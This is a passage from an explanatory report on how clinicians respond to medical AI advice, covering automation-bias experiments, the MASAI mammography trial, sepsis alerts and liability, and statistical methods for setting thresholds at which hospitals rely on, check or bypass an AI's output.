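Physicians who followed the labels also saw much less of the evidence against the labels. A typical physician in the first experiment treated 27 of the 30 "high" patients, which left only three to show how such patients fared without the drug. Physicians treated about 17 of the "low" patients and left 13 untreated, and their judgement of the drug's effect on this group was almost exactly right. Even the treated patients provided only weak evidence, because recovery rates in groups of 27 and 17 could easily differ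 by 14 percentage points by chance.

Someone who began with reasonable confidence in the AI therefore had little reason to abandon it. Vinas and colleagues accept that some deference may have been appropriate, since the participants knew nothing else about the disease and had probably assumed someone had validated the AI. In practice, they would also have had patient histories and other sources.

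Small samples explain much less of the second experiment's results. A typical physician treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, and the two groups recovered at about the same rate. In both experiments, the rating for "high" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported that percentage without subtracting the patients who would have recovered anyway. Physicians could make that mistake without an AI, but the labels still lowered the ratings for "low" patients by about 20 points.

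In the first experiment, the physicians also reported their attitudes to AI and how reliable they thought this one was. Neither significantly affected how often they gave the drug, which is further evidence that stated trust is a poor guide to reliance.

### Wrong advice about tissue samples

The physicians in those experiments had only the AI's label to rely on, but the experts studied in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) could judge the evidence for themselves. These 28 pathology professionals estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They first judged every image without AI. After a two-week break, they judged the images again with estimates from a working AI that was accurate on about half of them and substantially wrong on the rest.

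The AI reduced participants' average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had unlimited time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. But a doctor who orders a genetic test may care less about the exact percentage than about whether it is above 25%, the minimum for direct DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, participants crossed this threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an earlier error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38. These changes left nine more estimates on the wrong side of the threshold, even though the AI made estimates more accurate on average.

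Rosbach and colleagues divide the 38 cases by all 560 estimates to get an automation bias rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% that earlier medical studies found. The chance that wrong advice will overturn a correct judgement must be higher than this rate, because the 560 estimates include many where the AI was right or the participant had already been wrong. But experts don't always give the same estimate twice, so some of the 38 changes might have happened anyway. No group repeated the task without AI to check this.

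The changes also differ in severity. If a pathologist overestimates the share of tumour cells, the genetic test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Underestimating it usually does less harm. The 7% figure counts both errors equally. There were 19 of these errors both with and without the ten-second limit, but their average size rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points under the limit. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.

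Non-specialists showed the same pattern in *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study of 50 general practitioners. Correct AI advice raised the share of correct skin diagnoses by 13 to 17 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by 24. The doctors became more confident after seeing the wrong advice, so they could not have used their confidence to tell that something was wrong.

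### Radiologists who gave AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found what looks like the opposite problem. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists worked with or without an AI's probabilities for various conditions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. Five chest radiology specialists supplied the standard for judging the answers.

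The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not use, did improve it. The radiologists' estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they had not ignored it. Their performance improved with the AI when it was highly confident and worsened when it was uncertain. The AI also improved their performance when they were unsure themselves and worsened it when they were confident.

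*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of GPT-4 that supports the same conclusion. Physicians who could use the model scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those who could not. The model alone scored 92%. The physicians would probably have scored higher if they had adopted more of its answers, although written cases leave out much of what a doctor learns by examining a patient.

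### How can both patterns be true?

It seems contradictory that clinicians give AI too little weight and that its errors mislead them. Agarwal and colleagues offer a model that can explain both. It uses odds, the probability that a disease is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Let O be the radiologist's odds from their own reading, and let R be the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times more likely its output is if the disease is present than if it is absent. The radiologist's final odds are

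final odds = Rᵇ × Oᵈ

A person who combines the evidence correctly has b = d = 1 and includes in R only the evidence the AI adds to their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists instead gave the AI less weight than their own judgement (b < d) and treated its evidence as independent of theirs, although both came largely from the same X-ray. If a radiologist already finds a shadow suspicious, an AI prediction based on the same shadow adds little evidence, but the radiologist counts the shadow again.

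One habit can lead to opposite errors, as this invented example shows. Suppose a missed disease is ten times as bad as a needless follow-up, so a follow-up is worth ordering when the probability of disease is above about 9%, as in the earlier tumour example. For both patients below, the AI's evidence is four times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The radiologist gives that evidence half its proper weight (b = 0.5), and so doubles the odds of disease instead of quadrupling them.

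| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist's own odds | 1 to 15 | 1 to 30 |
| What the AI adds | Nothing, because it reacted to the same shadow | New evidence |
| Correct probability | 6% | 12% |
| Radiologist's final probability | 12% | 6% |
| Result | Needless follow-up | Missed disease |

The radiologist treats the AI's advice the same way for both patients, but relies on it too much for Patient A and too little for Patient B. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the advice would still improve diagnoses if radiologists' only mistake were giving it too little weight. It can do harm because radiologists also double-count the evidence they share with the AI.

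A wrong answer can also mislead someone who gives it less than half the weight. In the pathology experiment, the final estimates were roughly a weighted average of the person's own judgement (55%) and the AI's (45%). A pathologist who first estimates 20% tumour cells and then sees an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%, above the 25% threshold.

The experiments differ in other ways too. The physicians who treated an invented disease had no image or training to check the AI's label against, so the label naturally influenced them strongly. The nurses' worst results came from the most misleading predictions, while Agarwal and colleagues averaged results across the AI's ordinary output. The studies therefore don't imply that clinicians in general should trust AI more or less. As in the law-school experiment described earlier, much of the loss comes from relying on the AI in the wrong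 cases.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. This is reasonable when errors are common enough to measure. But the experiment included 324 patients, so it provides little evidence about failures that happen in fewer than about 1% of cases. Sending a case to the AI alone also removes the person who might have noticed such a failure.

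### Early detection software in mammography

Mammography had an early version of these problems. From the late 1990s, US clinics used computer-aided detection, software that marked suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues compared 43 clinics, seven of which had adopted it. In those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about 20%. The number of cancers found hardly changed, going from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. Even if this increase was real, there were about 600 more false alarms for each additional cancer found.

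Constance Lehman and colleagues studied more than 600,000 digital mammograms in 2015, by which time radiologists had years of experience with the software. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both with and without it. The 107 radiologists who had worked both ways found 83.3% of cancers with the software and 89.6% without it. Some may have paid less attention to areas the software had not marked. Neither study assigned the software at random, so differences between clinics or patients could account for part of the results.

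### The MASAI trial

The best evidence about current practice comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard mammography screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In AI-supported screening, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

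*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the trial's final results. It focuses on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The table combines these results with the detection rates that Sánchez reports from an earlier analysis of the trial.

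| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

Radiologists also had to do 44% fewer readings with the AI. In the trial, they found more cancers without the extra false alarms that had come with the older software. Many Swedish regions have begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

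The evidence on missed cancers is weaker than the evidence on detection. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Screening found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000, so most of the additional cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within the next two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have harmed the woman, which is known as overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

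MASAI's design also limited the harm a mistaken AI score could do. A low score removed the second radiologist but not the first, so a cancer went unnoticed only if the first radiologist missed it too. Removing the second reader still took away some protection. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the software version used in MASAI with a newer one on past mammograms. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, so under MASAI's rule the other 55% would have had one reader instead of two. But two radiologists had usually already missed these cancers, and some were probably not yet visible, so the top scores could also help radiologists find more of them.

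### Could MASAI have detected a one-in-100,000 harm?

About 53,000 women had AI-supported screening in the trial. Suppose it severely harms one woman in 100,000, in a way so distinctive that doctors would recognise the cause at once. The expected number of cases in the trial is 0.53, and the chance of seeing none is

(1 − 0.00001)^53,000 ≈ 59%

If there were no cases in a group of 53,000 women, the rule of three would rule out only rates above about one in 17,700. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take 300,000 women in the AI group, almost six times as many.

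A harm that looked like something ordinary would be far harder to detect. If the AI leads a radiologist to overlook a cancer, the result is an interval cancer like any other, and standard screening already had 176 of those per 100,000 women. Let p be this background rate and δ the increase that the trial has to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the number of women needed in each group is about

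n ≈ 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

With p = 0.00176 and δ = 0.00001, each group would need about 280 million women.

The MASAI trial was designed to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, or 35 extra cases per 100,000 women, so it was not looking for rare failures. The final best estimate was 21 fewer cases per 100,000, but the result is compatible with anything from about 62 fewer to 32 more.

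A separate harm to one woman in 100,000 would have to be about 21 times as bad as an interval cancer to cancel out that estimated benefit, and few harms to one person are that severe. So if errors affect one woman at a time, the trial's inability to detect such a rare harm is a weak reason to reject AI-supported screening.

The risk of many errors happening together is a better reason for caution. A faulty update could give low scores to every mammogram in a region for weeks. Averaged over many years, this might add only one harmed woman per 100,000, but a trial that used one version of the software over 20 months would probably miss it. Clinics that adopt a newer version can't assume that the trial tested its failures. In the comparison, the newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. This is good evidence of an average improvement, but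 not of safety against a rare fault.

### Polyps found with and without AI

Colonoscopy raises a different concern about how AI affects clinicians' own skill. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI increased the share with at least one detected adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, from 40.4% to 54.8%. Most of the additional growths detected were smaller than 10 mm. Small growths are generally less dangerous than large ones, so the rise in detections probably overstates the reduction in harm. The trial did not measure how many patients later developed cancer.

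In another study, doctors' detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. If AI use caused the fall, patients would be worse off when the system was unavailable, and doctors might also be less able to notice what it had missed. But the study only compared periods before and after routine use began, so differences between patients or growing workloads could also explain the fall.

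### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and hospitals use software to alert staff to patients who may be developing it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a widely used model from Epic, a large US health records software company, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. At the alert level they examined, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis, and missed another 1,709 that did. Sánchez reports its area under the curve as 0.63, meaning the model gave a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

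Staff learned nothing new from many of the true alerts because they had already started treatment. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 alerts. If each alert took ten minutes to investigate, staff would spend more than six hours for each such patient. That could be worthwhile because sepsis can be fatal, but it would take time away from the care of other patients.

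Alerts can also affect how staff respond to later ones. *Transforming clinical data into wisdom*, a 2020 article for nurse leaders, describes how sepsis alerts interrupt nurses over patients who are clearly not at risk, until the nurses tire of them. This is the disuse that Parasuraman and Riley described, and it adds to the harm of a false alarm. If a nurse learns from 37 unhelpful alerts to dismiss the 38th, the patient who needed it gets no benefit from the system. The evidence that the alerts are usually unhelpful is stronger than the evidence about how they affect nurses, because Wong and colleagues measured the model's accuracy, not how staff responded.

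### Grading errors by severity

Unlike detection rates and alert counts, *First, do NOHARM*, the benchmark of medical advice described earlier, distinguishes a mistake that wastes a patient's afternoon from one that kills the patient. Most of the severe errors it recorded were omissions, which should be especially hard for a reviewer to catch because nothing on the page is wrong. The nurses in Morey, Rayo and Woods's experiment faced a similar problem when a low estimate of risk gave them no reason to look again.

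The benchmark is better for comparing systems than for proving that one is safe. It has 100 cases, so a system with no severe errors on the benchmark could still make them in up to 3% of similar cases. To measure much lower rates, physicians would have to grade thousands of cases.

### What doctors risk by overriding AI

A doctor deciding whether to follow an AI also has to consider the risk of a lawsuit. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reported on experiments in which mock jurors judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. The main study, published in NEJM AI in 2025, had more than 1,300 participants (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). One case involved a brain bleed that caused permanent damage, and the other a lung cancer that killed the patient. The table shows the share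 of jurors who sided with the patient, including comparison figures from 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025).

| What jurors learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

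Jurors blamed the radiologist more often for overriding a correct warning. This is partly reasonable, since a warning is a reason to look again. But the jurors saw only a case in which the warning was correct and the patient suffered. A radiologist has to decide about each warning without knowing whether it is correct, and many are false alarms.

Jurors assigned less blame when they learned the AI's false omission rate, the share of its all-clear results that are wrong. With that information, 34.0% and 56.4% sided with the patient, compared with 50.0% and 65.2% in the second row. The second row is the natural comparison because the false omission rate matters most when the AI also found nothing.

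Doctors have a private incentive to act on flags that, for their patients' sake, they should dismiss. Suppose a missed bleed is 20 times as bad for patients as a needless follow-up. A follow-up is then worthwhile if the flag has more than a 1 in 21 chance of being right, or 4.8%. If a radiologist's own losses were in the same proportion, and a flag raised the expected loss from a missed bleed by 29%, as the brain-bleed results suggest, the threshold would fall to 3.7%, a fairly small change. If the radiologist bears only a tenth of the harm from a needless follow-up, the threshold is about 0.5% even without the juries' reaction to AI, and about 0.4% with it. Doctors ordered unnecessary tests to protect themselves long before AI, and AI's main effect may be to give them many more flags to worry about.

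The experiment found no comparable incentive to look harder when the AI finds nothing. Jurors did not judge a radiologist who missed what the AI had also missed significantly more harshly or more leniently than one who had worked without AI. For patients, a missed abnormality may be the AI's most dangerous kind of failure, and a second look at a scan it has cleared could save a life. But that second look takes the radiologist's time, and skipping it brings no greater legal risk.

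Mock jurors receive far less detail than real ones, and Bettelheim notes that there are few legal precedents. A follow-up study suggests that how the radiologist worked also affects blame. In its version of the brain-bleed case, 75% of jurors blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, but 53% blamed one who had read it twice, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. Both radiologists missed the bleed. A second reading may protect both the patient and the doctor, but it takes some of the time that AI is supposed to save.

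In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*). Such a law could reduce the legal risk of overriding a false alarm, but only if it covered doctors who reject the AI's advice as well as those who follow it. Protecting only doctors who follow the AI would give them another reason to defer to it, while protecting every decision would weaken the legal incentive to check its output. The association also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data, which would give the companies more reason to prevent harm from their products.

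## How should a threshold for relying on an AI be set?

A radiologist who fears a lawsuit may act on more of an AI's warnings than is good for patients or for the hospital that pays for the follow-ups. The hospital can limit this by deciding in advance which outputs staff should accept, which they should check, and which cases they should handle without the AI. It can do so in five steps.

1. Sort cases by how much harm an uncorrected error would do.
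2. Estimate the AI's failure rate in each class, or put an upper bound on it.
3. Measure what share of the AI's errors reviewers catch, and what share of correct outputs they wrongly reject.
4. Measure how often people err when they do the work alone, and what that work costs.
5. In each class, choose the option with the lowest expected loss.

This usually produces two thresholds for each class. Staff should rely on the AI if its failure rate is below the lower threshold and check its output if the rate is between the two. If the rate is above the upper threshold, a person should do the work.

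### Testing and treatment thresholds

Doctors who suspect a disease face a similar choice. They can withhold treatment, treat at once or order a test first. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two probabilities of disease that separate these options. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the testing threshold, treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold, and test and act on the result if it is in between.

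The formulas appear in a review by de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*. Let a be the harm from treating a healthy patient and b the benefit from treating a sick one. If no test is available, the threshold for treatment is a/(a + b), as in the tumour example. If a test detects a share s of sick patients and gives a false positive for a share f of healthy ones, this single threshold splits into two:

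testing threshold = f·a / (f·a + s·b)

test-treatment threshold = (1 − f)·a / ((1 − f)·a + (1 − s)·b)

Suppose the benefit is ten times the harm, so that the threshold without a test is again about 9%, and the test detects 90% of sick patients with 5% false positives. The doctor should then test when the probability of disease is between about 0.5% and 49%. Testing a patient whose probability is 0.3% would be pointless, because a positive result would raise it only to about 5%, below the 9% needed to justify treatment.

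An error in an AI's output corresponds to a disease that a patient may have. Relying on the output is like withholding treatment, checking it is like testing, and giving the case to a person is like treating. But the formulas have to be adapted, because checking takes time and effort and people who do the work also make errors.

### A worked example

The earlier rule for checking compared the expected loss from accepting an AI's output, p·L, with the loss from checking it, c + p·(1 − d)·L + (1 − p)·f·M. A third option is to have a person do the work alone. If this costs w per case and the person errs at rate h, the expected loss is w + h·L.

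Setting the losses from accepting and checking equal gives the lower threshold for p, and setting the losses from checking and human work equal gives the upper one:

lower = (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M)

upper = (w + h·L − c − f·M) / ((1 − d)·L − f·M)

Suppose a check costs 2 (c), and the reviewer catches half of the AI's errors (d) but wrongly overrides 1% of its correct outputs (f). Each false override costs 100 (M), an average of 1 per correct output checked. Doing the work by hand costs 20 (w), and people make errors in 0.2% of cases (h). An uncorrected error costs 200 in a routine case and 10,000 in an urgent one.

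| | Rely on the AI | Check its output | Use a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cases (L = 200) | Failure rate below 3.0% | 3.0% to 17.6% | Above 17.6% |
| Urgent cases (L = 10,000) | Failure rate below 0.06% | 0.06% to 0.74% | Above 0.74% |

If the AI errs in 1% of routine cases and 1% of urgent ones, the hospital should accept its routine outputs without a check and give urgent cases to a person. If no check were available, each kind of case would have a single threshold, 10.2% for routine cases and 0.4% for urgent ones. (The earlier hospital example had a threshold of 0.2% because it assumed error-free manual work.) In this example, a check is not worth using at any failure rate if it costs more than about 9 in a routine case or 19 in an urgent one.

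The first step, sorting the cases, matters even if the AI is equally reliable in every class. Suppose a tenth of cases are urgent, and the AI errs in 0.3% of urgent and non-urgent cases alike. A hospital that used only the average severity, 1,180, would calculate a lower threshold of about 0.5%. Because the error rate is below that threshold, the hospital would accept every output, at an expected loss of 3.5 per case. Checking only the urgent cases would reduce the expected loss to 2.3 per case.

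Sorting urgent cases as routine can greatly increase the expected loss. If one in 1,000 cases sorted as routine is actually urgent, and the AI gets half of those urgent cases wrong, those errors add 5 to the expected loss per case sorted as routine, compared with 0.6 from its other errors. This is a reason not to let the AI that handles a case also decide how urgent it is.

For the second step, the hospital can use the rule of three. To justify relying on the AI, it needs about 100 trials without a failure for routine cases and 5,000 for urgent ones. To justify checking the AI's output on urgent cases instead of doing the work by hand, it needs only about 400. The hospital could therefore begin by checking every urgent output, and stop only after thousands were correct.

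Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires cases with known correct answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that a single verdict on each output generally can't establish the AI's accuracy if reviewers err at an unknown rate. Repeated reviews or a panel of experts can come closer to the right answers, but they cost more. The thresholds depend on reviewers' accuracy, so measuring it is worth some expense. If reviewers caught 30% of the errors in urgent cases instead of 50%, checking would be the best choice only between 0.10% and 0.53%.

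The example leaves out the work of redoing a case after a reviewer catches an error, but including it would change the routine thresholds only to about 3.3% and 15.9%. The example also assumes that reviewers always demand the same amount of evidence before they reject an output. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that the equivalent assumption about medical tests leads doctors to test too little, because the best balance between misses and false alarms changes with the probability of disease. In the signal detection model from the section on rare events, the reviewer's criterion is close to optimal at the lower threshold. At a failure rate of 17.6%, however, the same reviewer would do better to reject about 6% of correct outputs and catch 79% of errors. Checking would then have a total expected loss of about 15 per case, compared with 20 for human work, so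 it would remain worthwhile at higher failure rates.

### When the severity is uncertain

A hospital may know the cost of a check fairly precisely but have only a rough idea of L. The next table shows how the thresholds for urgent cases change if the estimate of 10,000 for L is ten times too high or too low.

| True cost of an urgent error | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.60% | 3.8% |
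| 10,000 | 0.06% | 0.74% |
| 100,000 | 0.006% | 0.43% |

As L rises, the lower threshold falls almost in proportion, while the upper one levels off at h/(1 − d), or 0.4%. At that error rate, a checked AI and a person working alone let through the same number of errors. Below it, higher stakes never justify giving the case to a person, because the person would let through more errors than the checked AI.

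If the AI errs in 0.5% of urgent cases, any of the three options could be best, depending on the true severity within this range. If the hospital can narrow L to between 3,000 and 30,000, checking is the best option for every L in that narrower range and any failure rate from 0.2% to 0.5%.

When the estimates don't settle the choice, the hospital can compare the losses from being wrong. At a failure rate of 0.1%, checking needlessly loses 2.5 per case if L is really 1,000, while skipping the check loses 47 per case if L is really 100,000. This favours checking unless the lower value of L is much more likely. A hospital that also limits the probability of its worst outcomes would first rule out any option that breaks the limit, then choose the remaining option with the lowest expected loss.

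Another approach is to set a maximum error rate instead of estimating L. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) simulates how accurate an AI must be to keep nurses' error rate below a target. For inexperienced nurses doing complex tasks, the AI must be at least 89% accurate for a target of 10%, and at least 78% accurate for a target of 20%. Tajima presents these figures as illustrative, since they are based on data from members of the public predicting the outcomes of speed dates. The simulation also counts only the errors that nurses take from the AI, so in the model a nurse who ignored it would never err. Choosing a target still requires judging severity, because an error rate of 10% might be tolerable for tidying notes but not for calculating doses.

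### Decision curve analysis

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis in 2006 to compare prediction models when people disagree about the right threshold. Suppose someone will act on a prediction whenever the probability of the event exceeds pₜ. In n cases, acting on the model's predictions produces TP true positives and FP false positives. Its net benefit is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · pₜ / (1 − pₜ)

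The threshold determines how much weight a false alarm gets relative to a true positive. A person who acts at a 5% threshold will accept 19 false alarms for each true one, so each false alarm cancels 1/19 of a true positive.

The method can also evaluate software that warns of possible AI errors. In an invented example, an AI makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. The warning software flags 15 of them along with 100 correct outputs, and staff redo everything it flags. At a threshold of 5%, the net benefit is 0.015 − 0.1/19, or about 0.0097. This is as good as catching 9.7 errors per 1,000 outputs with no false alarms. The net benefit is zero if staff redo nothing and −0.032 if they redo everything.

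A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds. In the example, following the warnings is better than redoing everything or redoing nothing at any threshold from about 0.6% to 13%, so staff who disagree about whether the threshold should be 2% or 10% can still agree to use the software. The analysis needs representative cases with known answers, but not an exact value for L. It gives every missed error the same weight, so a hospital should calculate net benefit separately for routine and urgent cases. Because net benefit is an average, the option with the highest value can still miss an error that kills a patient.

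### Rules for individual cases

An AI's risk of error also varies from case to case within a class. The MASAI rule described in the previous section used each mammogram's score to assign it to one or two radiologists. Researchers have developed several general methods for deciding when an AI should hand a case to a person.

An early rule for setting the threshold is the reject option, which the engineer C. K. Chow analysed in 1970. If an error causes a loss of L and handing over a case causes a loss of r, the AI should hand over any case in which its probability of error exceeds r/L. In the example, an error in an urgent case causes a loss of 10,000 and handing the case over causes a loss of 40, including the harm from human errors, so the threshold is 40/10,000, or 0.4%. If the AI's probability of error is accurate for every case, as the rule requires, no other rule that hands over the same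 share of cases will lead to fewer errors on average. The AI will still be wrong in some of the cases it keeps.

The reject option assigns the same penalty to every handover, although people find some cases harder than others. If the AI errs on 10% of blurred scans and radiologists err on 15%, handing over the blurred scans leads to more errors. Learning to defer trains a system on people's decisions and the correct answers, so that it hands over cases where a person is likely to do better. It can achieve a low average loss if future cases and people resemble those in the training data, but it does not guarantee good results on an individual case or with a new radiologist who has different weaknesses. The training also does little to prepare the system for failures so rare that they hardly appear in the data.

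Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't need accurate probabilities. It requires n cases with known answers that are statistically interchangeable with future ones, and a maximum possible loss B. It also requires a setting λ, such as the minimum confidence for accepting an output, that never increases the loss when it is raised. If R(λ) is the average loss in the n cases, the user chooses the lowest λ that satisfies

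(n·R(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. Adding B to the total is like assuming that one further case will turn out as badly as possible. If the worst loss, B, is 10,000 and the hospital will accept an average loss, α, of 10, it needs at least 999 cases even if it sees no errors.

The rule of three would require 3,000 cases because it limits the loss with 95% confidence for the particular sample the hospital has. The conformal limit holds only on average, both over the samples the hospital might have drawn and over patients. A mean loss of 10 could still leave 1% of patients each facing a one-in-ten chance of an error with a loss of 10,000.

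However a threshold is chosen, a fair test of it requires cases that were not used to choose it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold on one set of documents and testing it once on another. It also recommends reporting what share of outputs the system accepts and how many critical errors remain among the accepted outputs. If the share accepted is not reported, a system that accepts only its easiest 1% of cases could look almost perfect while saving hardly any work.

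### How much review does an AI need?

*The Checking Problem* measured how much of an AI's output people would have to review to keep the remaining errors to about 1% in financial tasks such as extracting fund terms and checking balances. When the AI stated no confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything, so the share was 100%. When the AI had to cite its sources and state its confidence, the share fell to 49%, and the error limit held on new cases in 17 of 20 tests. Choosing the cutoff with hindsight would have made the share look like 40%.

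Two AIs with almost the same accuracy can also need different amounts of review. *READY or Not* tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits, which asked questions such as whether a patient had developed kidney injury after a scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of audits and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% correct verdicts after review, people had to check 39.2% of GPT-5.4's audits but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

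The researchers accepted an audit if the AI's stated confidence was above a cutoff and assumed that a clinician would review the rest. They chose each system's cutoff on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified only if the test showed with 95% confidence that it met the target. Sonnet 5 needed less review because its stated confidence was a better guide to its errors. When one correct and one incorrect verdict were picked at random, Sonnet 5's stated confidence was higher for the correct one 68% of the time, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4.

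The exact size of the gap is less reliable than the explanation for it. After review, an estimated 86% of verdicts were correct for Sonnet 5 and 83% for GPT-5.4, so neither system's review rate is the minimum needed to reach 76%. Some systems reported so few confidence levels that their usable cutoffs were far apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five, and the only cutoff that met the requirement sent every case to review.

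No clinicians reviewed the audits for this comparison, so the researchers assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases they received. GPT-5.4 would qualify only if the true figure were at least about 81%, and Sonnet 5 only if it were at least about 68%. The target also counts all errors equally, and errors in up to 24% of cases are far more common than the rare failures that matter most here. Still, the result shows that accuracy alone can't predict how much review a system needs.

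### How people respond to the policy

When an AI hands over only the difficult cases, it can change how people decide them. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), 259 clinicians made decisions about patients with acute respiratory failure, with help from an inaccurate AI. Clinicians whose AI withheld predictions that were likely to be wrong made more accurate treatment decisions than those who saw every prediction, and their rate of needless treatment returned to the level of clinicians working alone. But they still left patients who needed treatment untreated more often than clinicians without AI did, perhaps because they took the missing prediction as reassurance. Only clinicians who were new to AI showed this increase.

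A threshold can account for how people respond to the AI's confidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measure how accurate people are after seeing each level of that confidence. Let x be the AI's probability, after calibration, that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the share of cases that people judge correctly when they see x. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The AI should decide when that probability exceeds V(x), and a person should decide otherwise. The designer doesn't need to know why people err, because V(x) already includes the effects of bias and reduced effort.

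In the first stage of an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 1,501 people each judged 30 factual statements with predictions from GPT-4o. When the AI was completely unsure, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was unsure. The researchers therefore let the AI decide cases below 33% or above 69% and gave the rest to people along with its predictions. They expected 75.1% of decisions to be correct, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 73.5% if people made every decision with its help.

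They then tested this policy and four others on new participants. They had forecast the result of each policy to within 1.6 percentage points, and the recommended policy achieved 74.9%. Showing people the AI's predictions on the cases they still handled made almost no difference.

The best policy changes as AI improves. In August 2026, the researchers used the same measurements of human accuracy to estimate how people would work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with internet access. The model matched the dataset's answers 86.4% of the time. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points over using the AI alone.

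The method would need changes to handle rare, severe errors. V(x) counts every error equally, so a hospital would have to measure misses and false alarms separately and weigh each by its harm. The hospital would also need a large number of human decisions on cases where the AI is almost certain, because rare failures would be hardest to spot there. The forecasts also assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see. This may be wrong if people and the AI rely on the same evidence, as when a radiologist and an AI read the same X-ray.

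### Who decides how bad an error is?

The person who chooses L is often not the person an error would harm. A company selling an AI gains from a low L because it makes checks look unnecessary. A hospital knows what a check costs but may not know how its patients compare a missed cancer with an avoidable operation. Patients can best judge how bad those outcomes would be for them, but few can judge how likely they are. The hospital could therefore consult patients about the losses, have clinicians estimate the probabilities, and publish both with the name of whoever approved the resulting thresholds.

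Medicine has no agreed way to make such judgements. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that the treatment threshold depends on how clinicians and informed patients weigh each risk and benefit, and that experts disagree about how to set it.

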